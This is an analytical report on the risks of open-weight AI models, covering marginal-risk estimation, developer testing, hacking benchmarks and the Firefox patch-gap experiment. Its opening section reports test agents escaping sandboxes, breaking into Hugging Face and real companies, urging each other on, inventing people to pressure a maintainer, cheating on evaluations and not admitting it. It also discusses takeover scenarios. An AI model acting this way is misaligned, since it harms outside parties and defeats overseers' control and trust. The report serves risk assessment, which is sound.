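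Nobody was trying to misuse the model in either case. The main near to mid-term risks that Eiras and colleagues expected do not include an agent that attacks strangers while doing what its operator asked.

### Agents that misbehave without a malicious user

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. The test machines had no direct internet access, but agents running a research model reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages. They also used the server to leave each other messages. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

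The agents went looking for solutions and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and took some private data. Most already had the hidden text by then, but they had read the benchmark's published code and reasoned that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the effort gained them nothing. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised. One paused over this until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

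The testing company Irregular had left internet access open by mistake, so Anthropic's models did not have to break out. Anthropic had told the models that they had no access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it recognised that the system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading its malicious package would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. A newer research model broke into one company's application, worked out that its target was real, and stopped. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar case, in which one of its models exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access.

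AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the British incident was not an escape. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5, which featured in 43 of the 122 runs, took 17 of those actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The worst was the attempt on the open-source project, in which an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting its code. AISI had seen nothing like it in earlier tests. It cannot yet say to what extent the agent believed its surroundings were real, and the instructions in some runs wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution.

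In the much milder case of Kimi K3, the model did not attack anyone. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the American company Frontier Security tested K3's defensive skills in August, using free software from AISI. The test environment blocked incoming connections but not outgoing ones. According to Business Standard, K3 discovered this while inspecting the environment, then went to the code-sharing site GitHub, where it found the benchmark's reference solutions and used them.

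Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, concluded from this that K3 lacks the guardrails of other models, which makes it "a very good hacking model", according to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. But looking up answers is not hacking, and K3 had trailed the frontier models in the hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI.

Closed models also cheat. Every model in UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to, and one common method was searching the internet for solutions. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter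 a good deal. Frontier Security reported an incident, not a rate, so its test can't show whether K3 is worse than these models. The test also doesn't show that K3 is more restrained than OpenAI's agents, because K3 could easily get the answers and had no reason to break in anywhere, while OpenAI's agents were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved.

*China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (The Next Web, 2026) reports researchers' warning that K3 may not be safer just because it hacked nobody. Their best reason is that anyone can run K3 as Frontier Security tested it. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all tested models with the filters that protect public users switched off, and Anthropic says its filters would have blocked what its models did. This is the company's own judgement, but it is plausible for behaviour as conspicuous as uploading malware. People who run K3 themselves have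 only the filters and barriers they set up, and Frontier Security's experience suggests that even specialists can leave a gap.

The developers' options afterwards differed even more. OpenAI deactivated its research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. Anthropic paused its cyber tests and built a monitor that blocks an agent's escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a human. Moonshot can train its next model differently, but existing copies of K3 will keep the tendency unless their users train it out.

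Retraining might help, because the tendency seems to come at least partly from training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 practice environments in which cheating could earn a high score. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. The same model before this training and several public Claude models did not misbehave as much. Such faults are also hard to keep out of training environments. When Anthropic froze its own for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged problems in more than 10% of them.

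### The lag and the threat of a takeover

Agents that cheat on tests are a long way from AI systems that take control from humans, but people who fear such a takeover have an obvious reason to worry about a model that nobody can switch off. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open models add only a limited amount to this danger, for roughly the following reasons.

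1. The best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. This has been so for several years and will probably continue.
2. Nobody yet knows how to align AI, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. So open models are not spoiling a situation that the large companies have under control.
3. If the large companies do learn to align their models, those models will have six months to warn people about dangerous open ones, prepare for them and plan a response.
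4. Even after the six months, the balance between attack and defence will favour the defenders.

He adds in a footnote that people with a model's weights can use the model but cannot improve on it, because improving on it takes the computing power of a leading developer. If it took less, a rogue group could start from an open model and overtake everyone else.

The six-month gap is about right as an average, but the leading developers have a longer head start because they have their models before the public does. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, stresses that the gap is shrinking and quotes AISI's warning that defenders have only a "short window" before today's best hacking abilities may become available without safeguards. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which gains if people distrust open models, but AISI has no such interest.

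The second premise overlooks that a developer can withdraw some dangerous models but not others. When OpenAI's agents ran out of control, the company found that one model was responsible for most of the damage and locked it away. If that model had been public, everyone with a copy would have had to do the same. Open weights can therefore make it harder to recover from a danger even if they did not cause it. Alexander could reply that a model clever enough to take over would not let its developer lock it away either, and that may be correct for a superintelligence. The reply is less convincing for the models of the next two or three years, which may be able to do serious damage but still be possible to stop.

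A six-month warning is useful only if the closed models give it honestly and people act on it. When AISI asked current models about their own cheating, they did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. This does not refute Alexander, who assumes aligned models, but it indicates that his assumption is a demanding one. People can also be slow to act. OpenAI's agents sent their first unauthorised message on May 12, and an internal team saw some of the activity later that month, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until July 20. That was ten weeks after the first message, more than a third of Alexander's six months.

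His fourth premise is the hardest to test. Defenders would have the stronger models and probably far more computing power, and a model of K3's size cannot spread to ordinary computers. These are good reasons to think that an open model would lose a direct contest for control, but weaker reasons to expect that everyone will be protected in the meantime. The Claude models got into real companies through weak passwords and other basic faults that could have been fixed without advanced AI. Alexander is probably right in his footnote that few people could push an open model past the frontier, though fine-tuning can improve particular skills.

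The argument holds up fairly well for a takeover, provided that the lag lasts and the leading developers solve a problem they have not solved yet. Alexander finds human misuse more troubling, but he opposes campaigning for a ban now. He expects AI to make small attacks somewhat worse before it makes catastrophic ones possible, and thinks governments will react strongly to the first small disaster. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the small disaster might not come first. A ban passed after an attack could stop new releases and force hosting companies to drop existing models, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded, including copies of the model the attackers had used.

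## How to estimate the harm an open release adds

Nobody can recall a published model, but how much that matters depends on what the copies let people do that they could not have done anyway. Marginal risk is the usual name for the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to assess it. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or host open models, but the idea won support well beyond them. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* recorded a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness this way.

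### Six steps for one kind of misuse

Kapoor and colleagues assess one kind of misuse at a time in six steps, based on threat modelling in computer security. The table shows the steps applied to one of their examples, sexual images altered to depict a real person without consent.

| Step | What the analyst has to find out | Altered intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | Individuals and online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
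| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | Photoshop and face-swapping tools came first; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images of women |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Online platforms can take images down, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add | People can fine-tune a model to depict a specific person, and non-experts can then use it |
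| Ease of defence | Whether defences can adapt | Nobody can stop general image models from spreading, but a crackdown on specially tailored ones is feasible |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could change the answer | People will go on misusing models that are already public, even if later ones have better safeguards |

They concluded that open models added considerable risk here. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, though they were writing about the models of early 2024.

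Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. One of these, a 2023 study of spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to the victim), described the threat but left out the defences already in place. An incomplete study may be right about the danger, but on its own it can't show how much of the danger comes from open models. Kapoor and colleagues think the research has been so contentious because researchers answered different parts of the question under different assumptions.

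Even a complete analysis would not settle whether to publish a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and cannot cover kinds of harm that nobody has thought of yet.

### A formula, with invented numbers

The six steps are questions, not arithmetic, but the quantity they are after can be written as a formula:

added harm = sum over groups of (attempts × rise in success rate × damage per success)

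Suppose two groups, each a different kind of would-be offender, attempt some kind of crime. The rise in a group's success rate is its rate with the open model minus its rate with the best alternative. All the numbers here are invented.

| Group | Attempts a year | Success with web search | Success with the open model | Damage per success (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 20,000 |
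| Skilled offenders | 200 | 20% | 25% | 500,000 |

If web search is the best alternative, the open model raises the novices' success rate by two percentage points, which adds 200 successes and 4 million dollars of harm a year. It raises the skilled offenders' success rate by five points. That adds only 10 successes a year, but each does far more damage, so the added harm is 5 million dollars. The total added harm is 9 million dollars a year.

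Now suppose that offenders could already use an equally capable closed model. Its safeguards fail in 25% of novices' attempts and 80% of skilled offenders' attempts, and anyone they stop goes back to web search. Without the open model, novices would succeed 1.5% of the time and skilled offenders 24% of the time. The open model raises the success rate by 1.5 percentage points for novices, which adds 3 million dollars in harm, and by one point for skilled offenders, which adds 1 million. The total added harm falls from 9 million to 4 million dollars.

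The remainder in each group is the share of attempts that the closed model's safeguards would have stopped, which is three quarters of the novices' 4 million and a fifth of the skilled offenders' 5 million. The open release would add nothing if the safeguards always failed, and the full 9 million if they never did. Making the closed model more capable does not change this, because an offender blocked by its safeguards can still use the open one. So people who disagree about open release may be disagreeing about how well closed models' safeguards work.

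According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave two models offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks. The open GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while the closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. This suggests that the closed model's safeguards rarely fail on plain requests, but people who disguise a harmful project, or split it into harmless-looking questions, would probably get more help. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe without checking how good its defences are.

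The formula can also give too low an answer because it holds the number of attempts fixed. Some people may try only because they can work in private, with no account to lose. If the open model led novices to make another 5,000 attempts, they would succeed 450 times a year instead of 150, and their share of the added harm would double to 6 million dollars.

The groups can also help one another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. It points out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, so that ordinary users only have to download it. An estimate that assumes novices have nothing better than a model they fine-tuned themselves would miss this.

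### When the baseline moves

The best alternative can also be another open model, and then a new release will usually seem to add very little harm. Suppose that novices succeed 1% of the time with web search, as before, and that each of ten successive open models raises their success rate by half a percentage point. Each release adds 1 million dollars of harm a year compared with the model before it, so a developer willing to publish anything that adds less than 2 million would publish all ten. After the tenth release, novices would succeed 6% of the time, and the yearly harm would be 10 million dollars higher than with web search alone.

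The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up in this way. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, objects that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with "a moving target". It adds that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. New open models also came out while OpenAI was preparing the release. Two of the strongest, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, appeared after the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio had finished comparing gpt-oss with other models.

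Measuring every release from a fixed starting point overstates the harm that later releases add. The tenth developer would be blamed for 10 million dollars of harm, although withholding its model would prevent only 1 million. The latest alternative is the right comparison for a developer that wants to know what its own decision will change. A fixed date or an absolute limit suits a government deciding how capable open models should be allowed to become. But a developer that compares its model only with the latest alternative can excuse itself too easily. If two companies have equally capable models ready, each can claim that its own release adds no harm because of the other's.

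### What irreversibility adds

So far the formula gives harm per year. An open model can keep causing harm for as long as people find it useful, while a developer can withdraw a closed one. The difference matters most when the developer is unsure of its estimate.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its model will add 1 million dollars of harm a year and a 10% chance that it will add 100 million. Over three years, an open release would cause 32.7 million dollars of harm on average, 30 million of it from the unlikely bad case. Now suppose a closed service would do the same harm each month, but in the bad case the developer would notice after three months and switch the model off. The average falls to 5.2 million, so the ability to withdraw the model prevents 27.5 million dollars of harm on average.

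When an estimate of the harm is uncertain, a developer has a reason to wait, because it can release a closed model later but cannot withdraw a model once it is open. But people go without the benefits of an open release while the developer waits, and those benefits also last. For example, researchers can keep repeating experiments on a model they have downloaded, while developers of closed models regularly retire theirs.

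Assuming that harm stays constant for three years is crude. The harm an old model adds will shrink as better alternatives appear and defenders adapt. It can also grow if people find better ways to fine-tune the model or connect it to new tools. Tse and colleagues therefore think a comparison on the day of release cannot show how much harm will follow.

### Abuse imagery and fraud

Synthetic child sexual abuse imagery is the clearest example of harm that open models have added. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tool for making it, citing sources including the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) explains that offenders prefer these models because they run offline on their own devices, where there are few opportunities for moderation.

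The fact that open models are the most common tool does not prove that they added harm, since offenders might otherwise have used something else. But the alternatives look poor, because altering images by hand takes skill and the developers of closed image models can enforce restrictions that users of open models easily get round. Open models have therefore probably raised the success rate a lot, compared with either older software or closed services. The number of attempts has probably risen too, because a person who has the software can make more images at almost no cost.

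Damage per success is harder to estimate. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the volume of material could overwhelm the police, in which case each new image would also make other abuse harder to investigate. Casper and colleagues identify the leading tool but do not count images or offenders. Their evidence is enough to conclude that the added harm is real, but not to quantify it.

Fraud is different because offenders already have good tools. They can write a convincing email themselves or use a closed model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports of criminals and other attackers using closed models. According to Kapoor and colleagues, existing defences already deal with the threat, because email filters catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. On that view, an open model does little to raise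 the success rate.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Kapoor and colleagues give no figures for how many messages the filters catch. Fraudsters also make so many attempts that a tiny rise in their success rate could matter. If they sent 100 million messages a year (another invented number), a rise of one thousandth of a percentage point would mean 1,000 more victims. Tse and colleagues worry more about volume. A closed service can attach a hidden mark to what its model produces, but people who run an open model can remove the mark, which makes large-scale phishing cheaper and harder to trace.

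The added harm from fraudulent email is probably small for each attempt and uncertain in total. The harm from cloned voices needs a separate estimate because email filters can't block phone calls.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before a release, developers cannot observe attempts at misuse or the resulting damage, so they test what a model can do and compare it with other models. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe the most thorough published example. They made gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, then tested that version. Other developers had reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a model that anyone can retrain.

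OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training tools and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build the model from scratch. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did not get worse at general science questions. OpenAI then gave the model a web browser and trained it on biology problems, including laboratory protocols with mistakes inserted by another model. It trained a separate version on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

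One test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score gave no information about what it knew. The altered version beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. On another test, which involved finding errors in laboratory protocols, the altered model scored below the experts despite its special training.

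OpenAI compared the altered model with its closed model o3 and with three open models. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It matched the open models on some tests and did slightly better on others. Its clearest lead over them was on a new set of questions about 52 laboratory procedures that experts had written down from their own work. Even the unaltered gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models on those questions. On SecureBio's tests, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. The extra training made little difference in hacking, and o3 still did better.

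OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before release. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, OpenAI's danger threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both. Asking both questions partly corrects for the moving baseline, because the first does not depend on what other developers have published. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk for this reason, since a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds only a little risk.

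The comparisons have errors in both directions. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models for harm, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. But it may have underestimated what an attacker could get out of gpt-oss, because its training sets were small, its tools were simple, and it did not try to restore the biology texts it had filtered out of the original training data.

The comparison with o3 has a different problem. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 that does not refuse, as a stand-in for what attackers could get by evading its safeguards. In terms of the formula, this assumes that a closed model's safeguards always fail, in which case an equally capable open model adds no harm. The result indicates that gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, but not how much more harm people could do with gpt-oss than with o3 as OpenAI sold it.

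Outside scrutiny was limited too. METR reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the model, or about better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that might retrain the model heavily and publish the result for others to build on. METR's main remaining concern was the "High" threshold. OpenAI said it had set its biology thresholds in advance but did not disclose them, so outsiders can read the scores but cannot check how close the model came to the "High" threshold.

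### What other developers do

Few developers have gone even this far. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the American research organisation RAND. They argue that most existing evaluation practices suit closed models and overlook the distinct risks of open ones. Only one family met all four of the practices they propose, and most met none.

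*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites this review among its evidence that developers rarely test their models under malicious fine-tuning. It adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously. One reason is that a tester has to consider every method an attacker might use, since any one that works is enough. According to Casper and colleagues, even an attack of thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. But attacks can differ in their data, length and training method, among other things, and testing every combination would take far too much computing power.

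Meanwhile, open models have probably been approaching the thresholds. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as "High" in biology in July 2025. If open models trail closed ones in biology by three to ten months, as they do in other areas, some had probably reached that level by May 2026, when RAND published its review.

Tse and colleagues try to fill the gap with a framework produced jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Zhipu, which develops the GLM models and so has a commercial interest in open release. Like Wallace and colleagues, they want developers to test what an attacker could turn a model into, and they want these tests to cover pruning, merging and other alterations as well as fine-tuning. They also want outside auditors to have full access to the weights, and developers to repeat the relevant tests after any important change to a model.

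The results place a model in a green, yellow or red zone. A developer may release a green model openly if its risk stays acceptable even without its safeguards. A yellow model should have a restricted or staged release, and the release of a red model should be suspended. Since users can remove an open model's safeguards and nobody can monitor what they do with it, an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The threshold also depends on how well society can withstand the harm, so the same model could be acceptable in one year and not in another. Developers have to weigh these factors using their overall judgement, which gives them considerable discretion.

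Tse and colleagues offer Zhipu's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Vetted security companies tested it first, then customers got access through a service, and Zhipu published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Even so, Anthropic, a competitor, likens the published model's ability to build cyberattack tools to that of Mythos Preview.

The framework also reintroduces the moving baseline. It reserves the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and recommends only light measures for models well below them. A model that deserved careful testing in 2026 could therefore qualify for light measures in 2028 because closed models had improved, even though it could do as much damage as before. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of how capabilities have accumulated across releases, which would catch this problem if the reviewers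 measured from a fixed starting point.

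## Cyberattacks and cyber defence

There is more evidence on how much open models help hackers than on most other kinds of misuse. Government testers have measured how well the models carry out attacks, researchers have tried one on a browser with about 200 million users, and several companies have reported on real crimes. Defenders need much the same skills as attackers. They have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and they often have to write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to make a program do something it should not) to prove that the flaw matters. An open release gives both sides these skills, though it may not help them equally.

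### The government test of Kimi K3

On July 23, 2026, UK AISI and CAISI released the results of two tests of K3. One was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark in which a model has to build an exploit for each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages. The other was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, on which GLM-5.2 had stalled. The exact percentages come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

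| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited fully, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, such as crashing the browser, so a score of 32.2% sounds more dangerous than it is. K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target.

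K3 did better on the network, where it finished the whole attack in one of ten runs. The two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. One success in ten might be enough for a criminal who can keep trying, but repeated attempts are easier on this network than on a real one. The test network had no defenders or security software, K3 faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route to the goal. On a real network, each failed attempt would give defenders a chance to catch the intruder. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in March that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

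The testers also switched off the American models' service-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The table therefore compares what the models can do, not what a criminal could get from them. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the test tasks. K3 is more useful to a criminal than a stronger closed model that refuses to help.

The Decoder suggests that K3's training data explains its weak hacking scores. The American government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained little about hacking. If this is right, closed developers' filters also slow the spread of hacking skill to open models. But the filters can't stop a developer from training its model on hacking directly, as Zhipu did a few weeks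 later.

### GLM-5.3 and other later models

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. According to the company's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen of Reuters, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws and confirm they are real, it scored 84.5% against 83.8%. It completed 130 attack-development tasks in a six-hour test, while Mythos 5 completed 247. GLM-5.3 was therefore about as good as the best closed models at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them.

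Anthropic has the opposite commercial interest, but its results are similar. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%), and Mythos Preview, the closed model of April 2026, did so in 56. The leading models in the British and American test succeeded in nearly half of their attempts. If the two set-ups are comparable, GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up with the Mythos of April but not with the best models of July. GLM-5.3 also solved 4% of a set of 100 harder tasks of Anthropic's own, where GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved none.

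Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks in 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, Help Net Security reported. In separate tests, leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

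According to *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu's description of the model, GLM-5.3 started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and made all its gains in the later stages of training, where its hacking ability grew faster than Zhipu expected. Zhipu had rewarded the model for finding flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it became better at exploiting them than its designers had intended, and more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another organisation with enough computing power and similar training tasks could presumably have improved them in much the same way, regardless of the test results at GLM-5.2's release.

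Other recent open models are much less capable. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested Apertus, a Swiss model, and found it significantly less useful for attacks than other common open-weight models. The company also found that the model formatted its answers too unreliably to automate attacks. Beam's developers left malicious software and collections of exploits out of its training data, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's ability to attack on its own as "competent but clearly bounded". Attackers have little reason to use either model if they can download GLM-5.3.

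### Attacking Firefox through its own repairs

All these scores come from benchmarks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI on current versions of a real browser. The experiment concerned the patch gap, the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers.

Firefox has a patch gap because Mozilla develops it in public and security fixes appear in the source code before the next version ships. Mozilla describes these fixes there as ordinary improvements, but anyone can still compare the old code with the new to try to work out what was wrong, then attack people who have the old version, though doing so used to take scarce expertise.

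*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how Epoch tested GLM-5.3. For each version of Firefox, Epoch gave the model the browser, a few simple tools and all the information public on the day of release. It told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached the released version, and gave no further help. The model had to recognise which code changes concerned security, choose the flaws to use and combine them. The attack succeeded if a web page could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

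GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between September 17 and October 26, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The published fixes alone did not give the model enough for an attack, because Firefox isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. To get past this barrier, the model rediscovered the same unpublished flaw each time. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159.0 on October 27, after Epoch reported it.

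Six successes out of six exaggerate the method's reliability, because all six depended on the same hidden flaw. Without it, the model might have failed every time. Epoch also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and did not succeed. However, GLM-5.3 did more than work out flaws from Mozilla's repairs. It also found the hidden flaw, which Mozilla's own staff had missed.

The timing is a bigger problem for Mozilla than the price. Mozilla released six versions in 40 days, or about one every seven days, which is too slow if an attack takes two days to build. An attacker who started on release day would have had about five days, on average, to use the attack before the next version came out, and longer against people who are slow to update.

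Closed models can also turn security fixes into exploits. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox fixes and 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model built eight working exploits from each set. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Epoch's experiment shows that a model anyone can download is now good enough to do this. Real attackers already move at this speed. Digital Today reports attacks on two software tools within 20 and 10 hours of a flaw being disclosed, though it does not say that the attackers used AI.

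Mozilla can't simply hide its fixes, because they are part of a public project. It already keeps some of its tests secret until an update ships, since a test can reveal how to trigger the flaw it checks for. On October 29 it announced that it would also space out some fixes, according to Thomas's *Pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the page and another to escape from it. If fixes for both kinds aren't visible at the same time, the attacker has to find one of the flaws without a hint. This makes an attack harder but doesn't shorten the gap. Spacing out fixes would also do less to slow down a model that can find the second flaw unaided, as GLM-5.3 did.

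### Which models criminals use

Most documented criminal use of AI has so far involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary by the British defence think tank RUSI. It cites reports from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google described criminals preparing a mass attack with an exploit they almost certainly developed with AI. Anthropic documented growing use of models to write malware and steal passwords. OpenAI shut down the accounts of a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT.

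This could mean that criminals prefer closed models, that open models were not good enough, or that investigators mostly see what happens on closed services. The last explanation must account for a good part of the finding. OpenAI could find the Cambodian scammers because they were using its service, but nobody keeps comparable records when criminals run a model on their own machines. The effect can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 criminals use closed models, 1,000 use open ones, and investigators learn of 10% of the first group and 1% of the second. Investigators would document 110 cases, 91% of them involving closed models, even though criminals used both kinds equally.

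Victims can't correct the record either, because they can seldom tell which model carried out an attack. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) about the July break-in, it had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but still did not know whether the model behind them was closed or open. The answer became public only because OpenAI admitted five days later that its own agents were responsible, which a criminal would not have done.

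Capability probably explains some of the difference, but only for advanced attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes documented misuse until 2025 as mostly assistive. Criminals used models to write better phishing messages, produce malware faster, translate text and research their targets. Open models could already do most of this. No open model was worth using for attacks that a model carries out by itself until mid-2026, and crimes committed since then may take months to appear in published reports.

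Closed services are convenient for criminals because they need no special hardware, and a criminal who can get past the safeguards has little reason to switch. Some have looked for alternatives anyway. In early 2025, sellers on criminal forums offered Xanthorox AI, a system built for hacking and meant to run on private machines, according to *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). In June 2026, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, according to a security consultant cited in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

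RUSI's finding is good evidence that closed models' safeguards fail often enough to matter. In Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues got past that model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on Claude. Anthropic has nonetheless reported misuse of Claude, so criminals evidently use better techniques. But RUSI's finding is very little evidence of how much crime involves open models, and a low count in the next few reports should not be very reassuring.

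### How Hugging Face investigated the break-in

Hugging Face noticed the intruder because it already used a language model to sort through security alerts. It then had to separate real damage from decoys across the agents' 17,000 actions and work out which passwords and access keys they had touched.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate the attack with closed models. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the attackers' data, including stolen access keys, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to install and check a capable model before they need one, but says it is not arguing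 against safeguards on closed services.

The episode has become a standard example in favour of open models, and it is a strong one on this point. An investigator who has the weights doesn't need anyone's permission to use the model. Vetted access to a closed model would solve part of the problem, but a company in the middle of an attack cannot wait for approval. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access only afterwards. Even with vetted access, the stolen keys would still go to an outside company.

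But Hugging Face is unusually well equipped. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that most organisations only have enough hardware to run small open models, which are weaker. A small firm could rent a large open model from a hosting company that does not filter requests, but it would then have to send its data to that company.

The attack itself is weaker evidence about open and closed models. The agents ran without the safeguards that customers face, and OpenAI says in its technical report that these would have detected what the agents did. The safeguards would therefore have hindered a criminal using an ordinary OpenAI account, but not one using an equally capable open model, and such models tend to be released within months.

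### Giving selected defenders a head start

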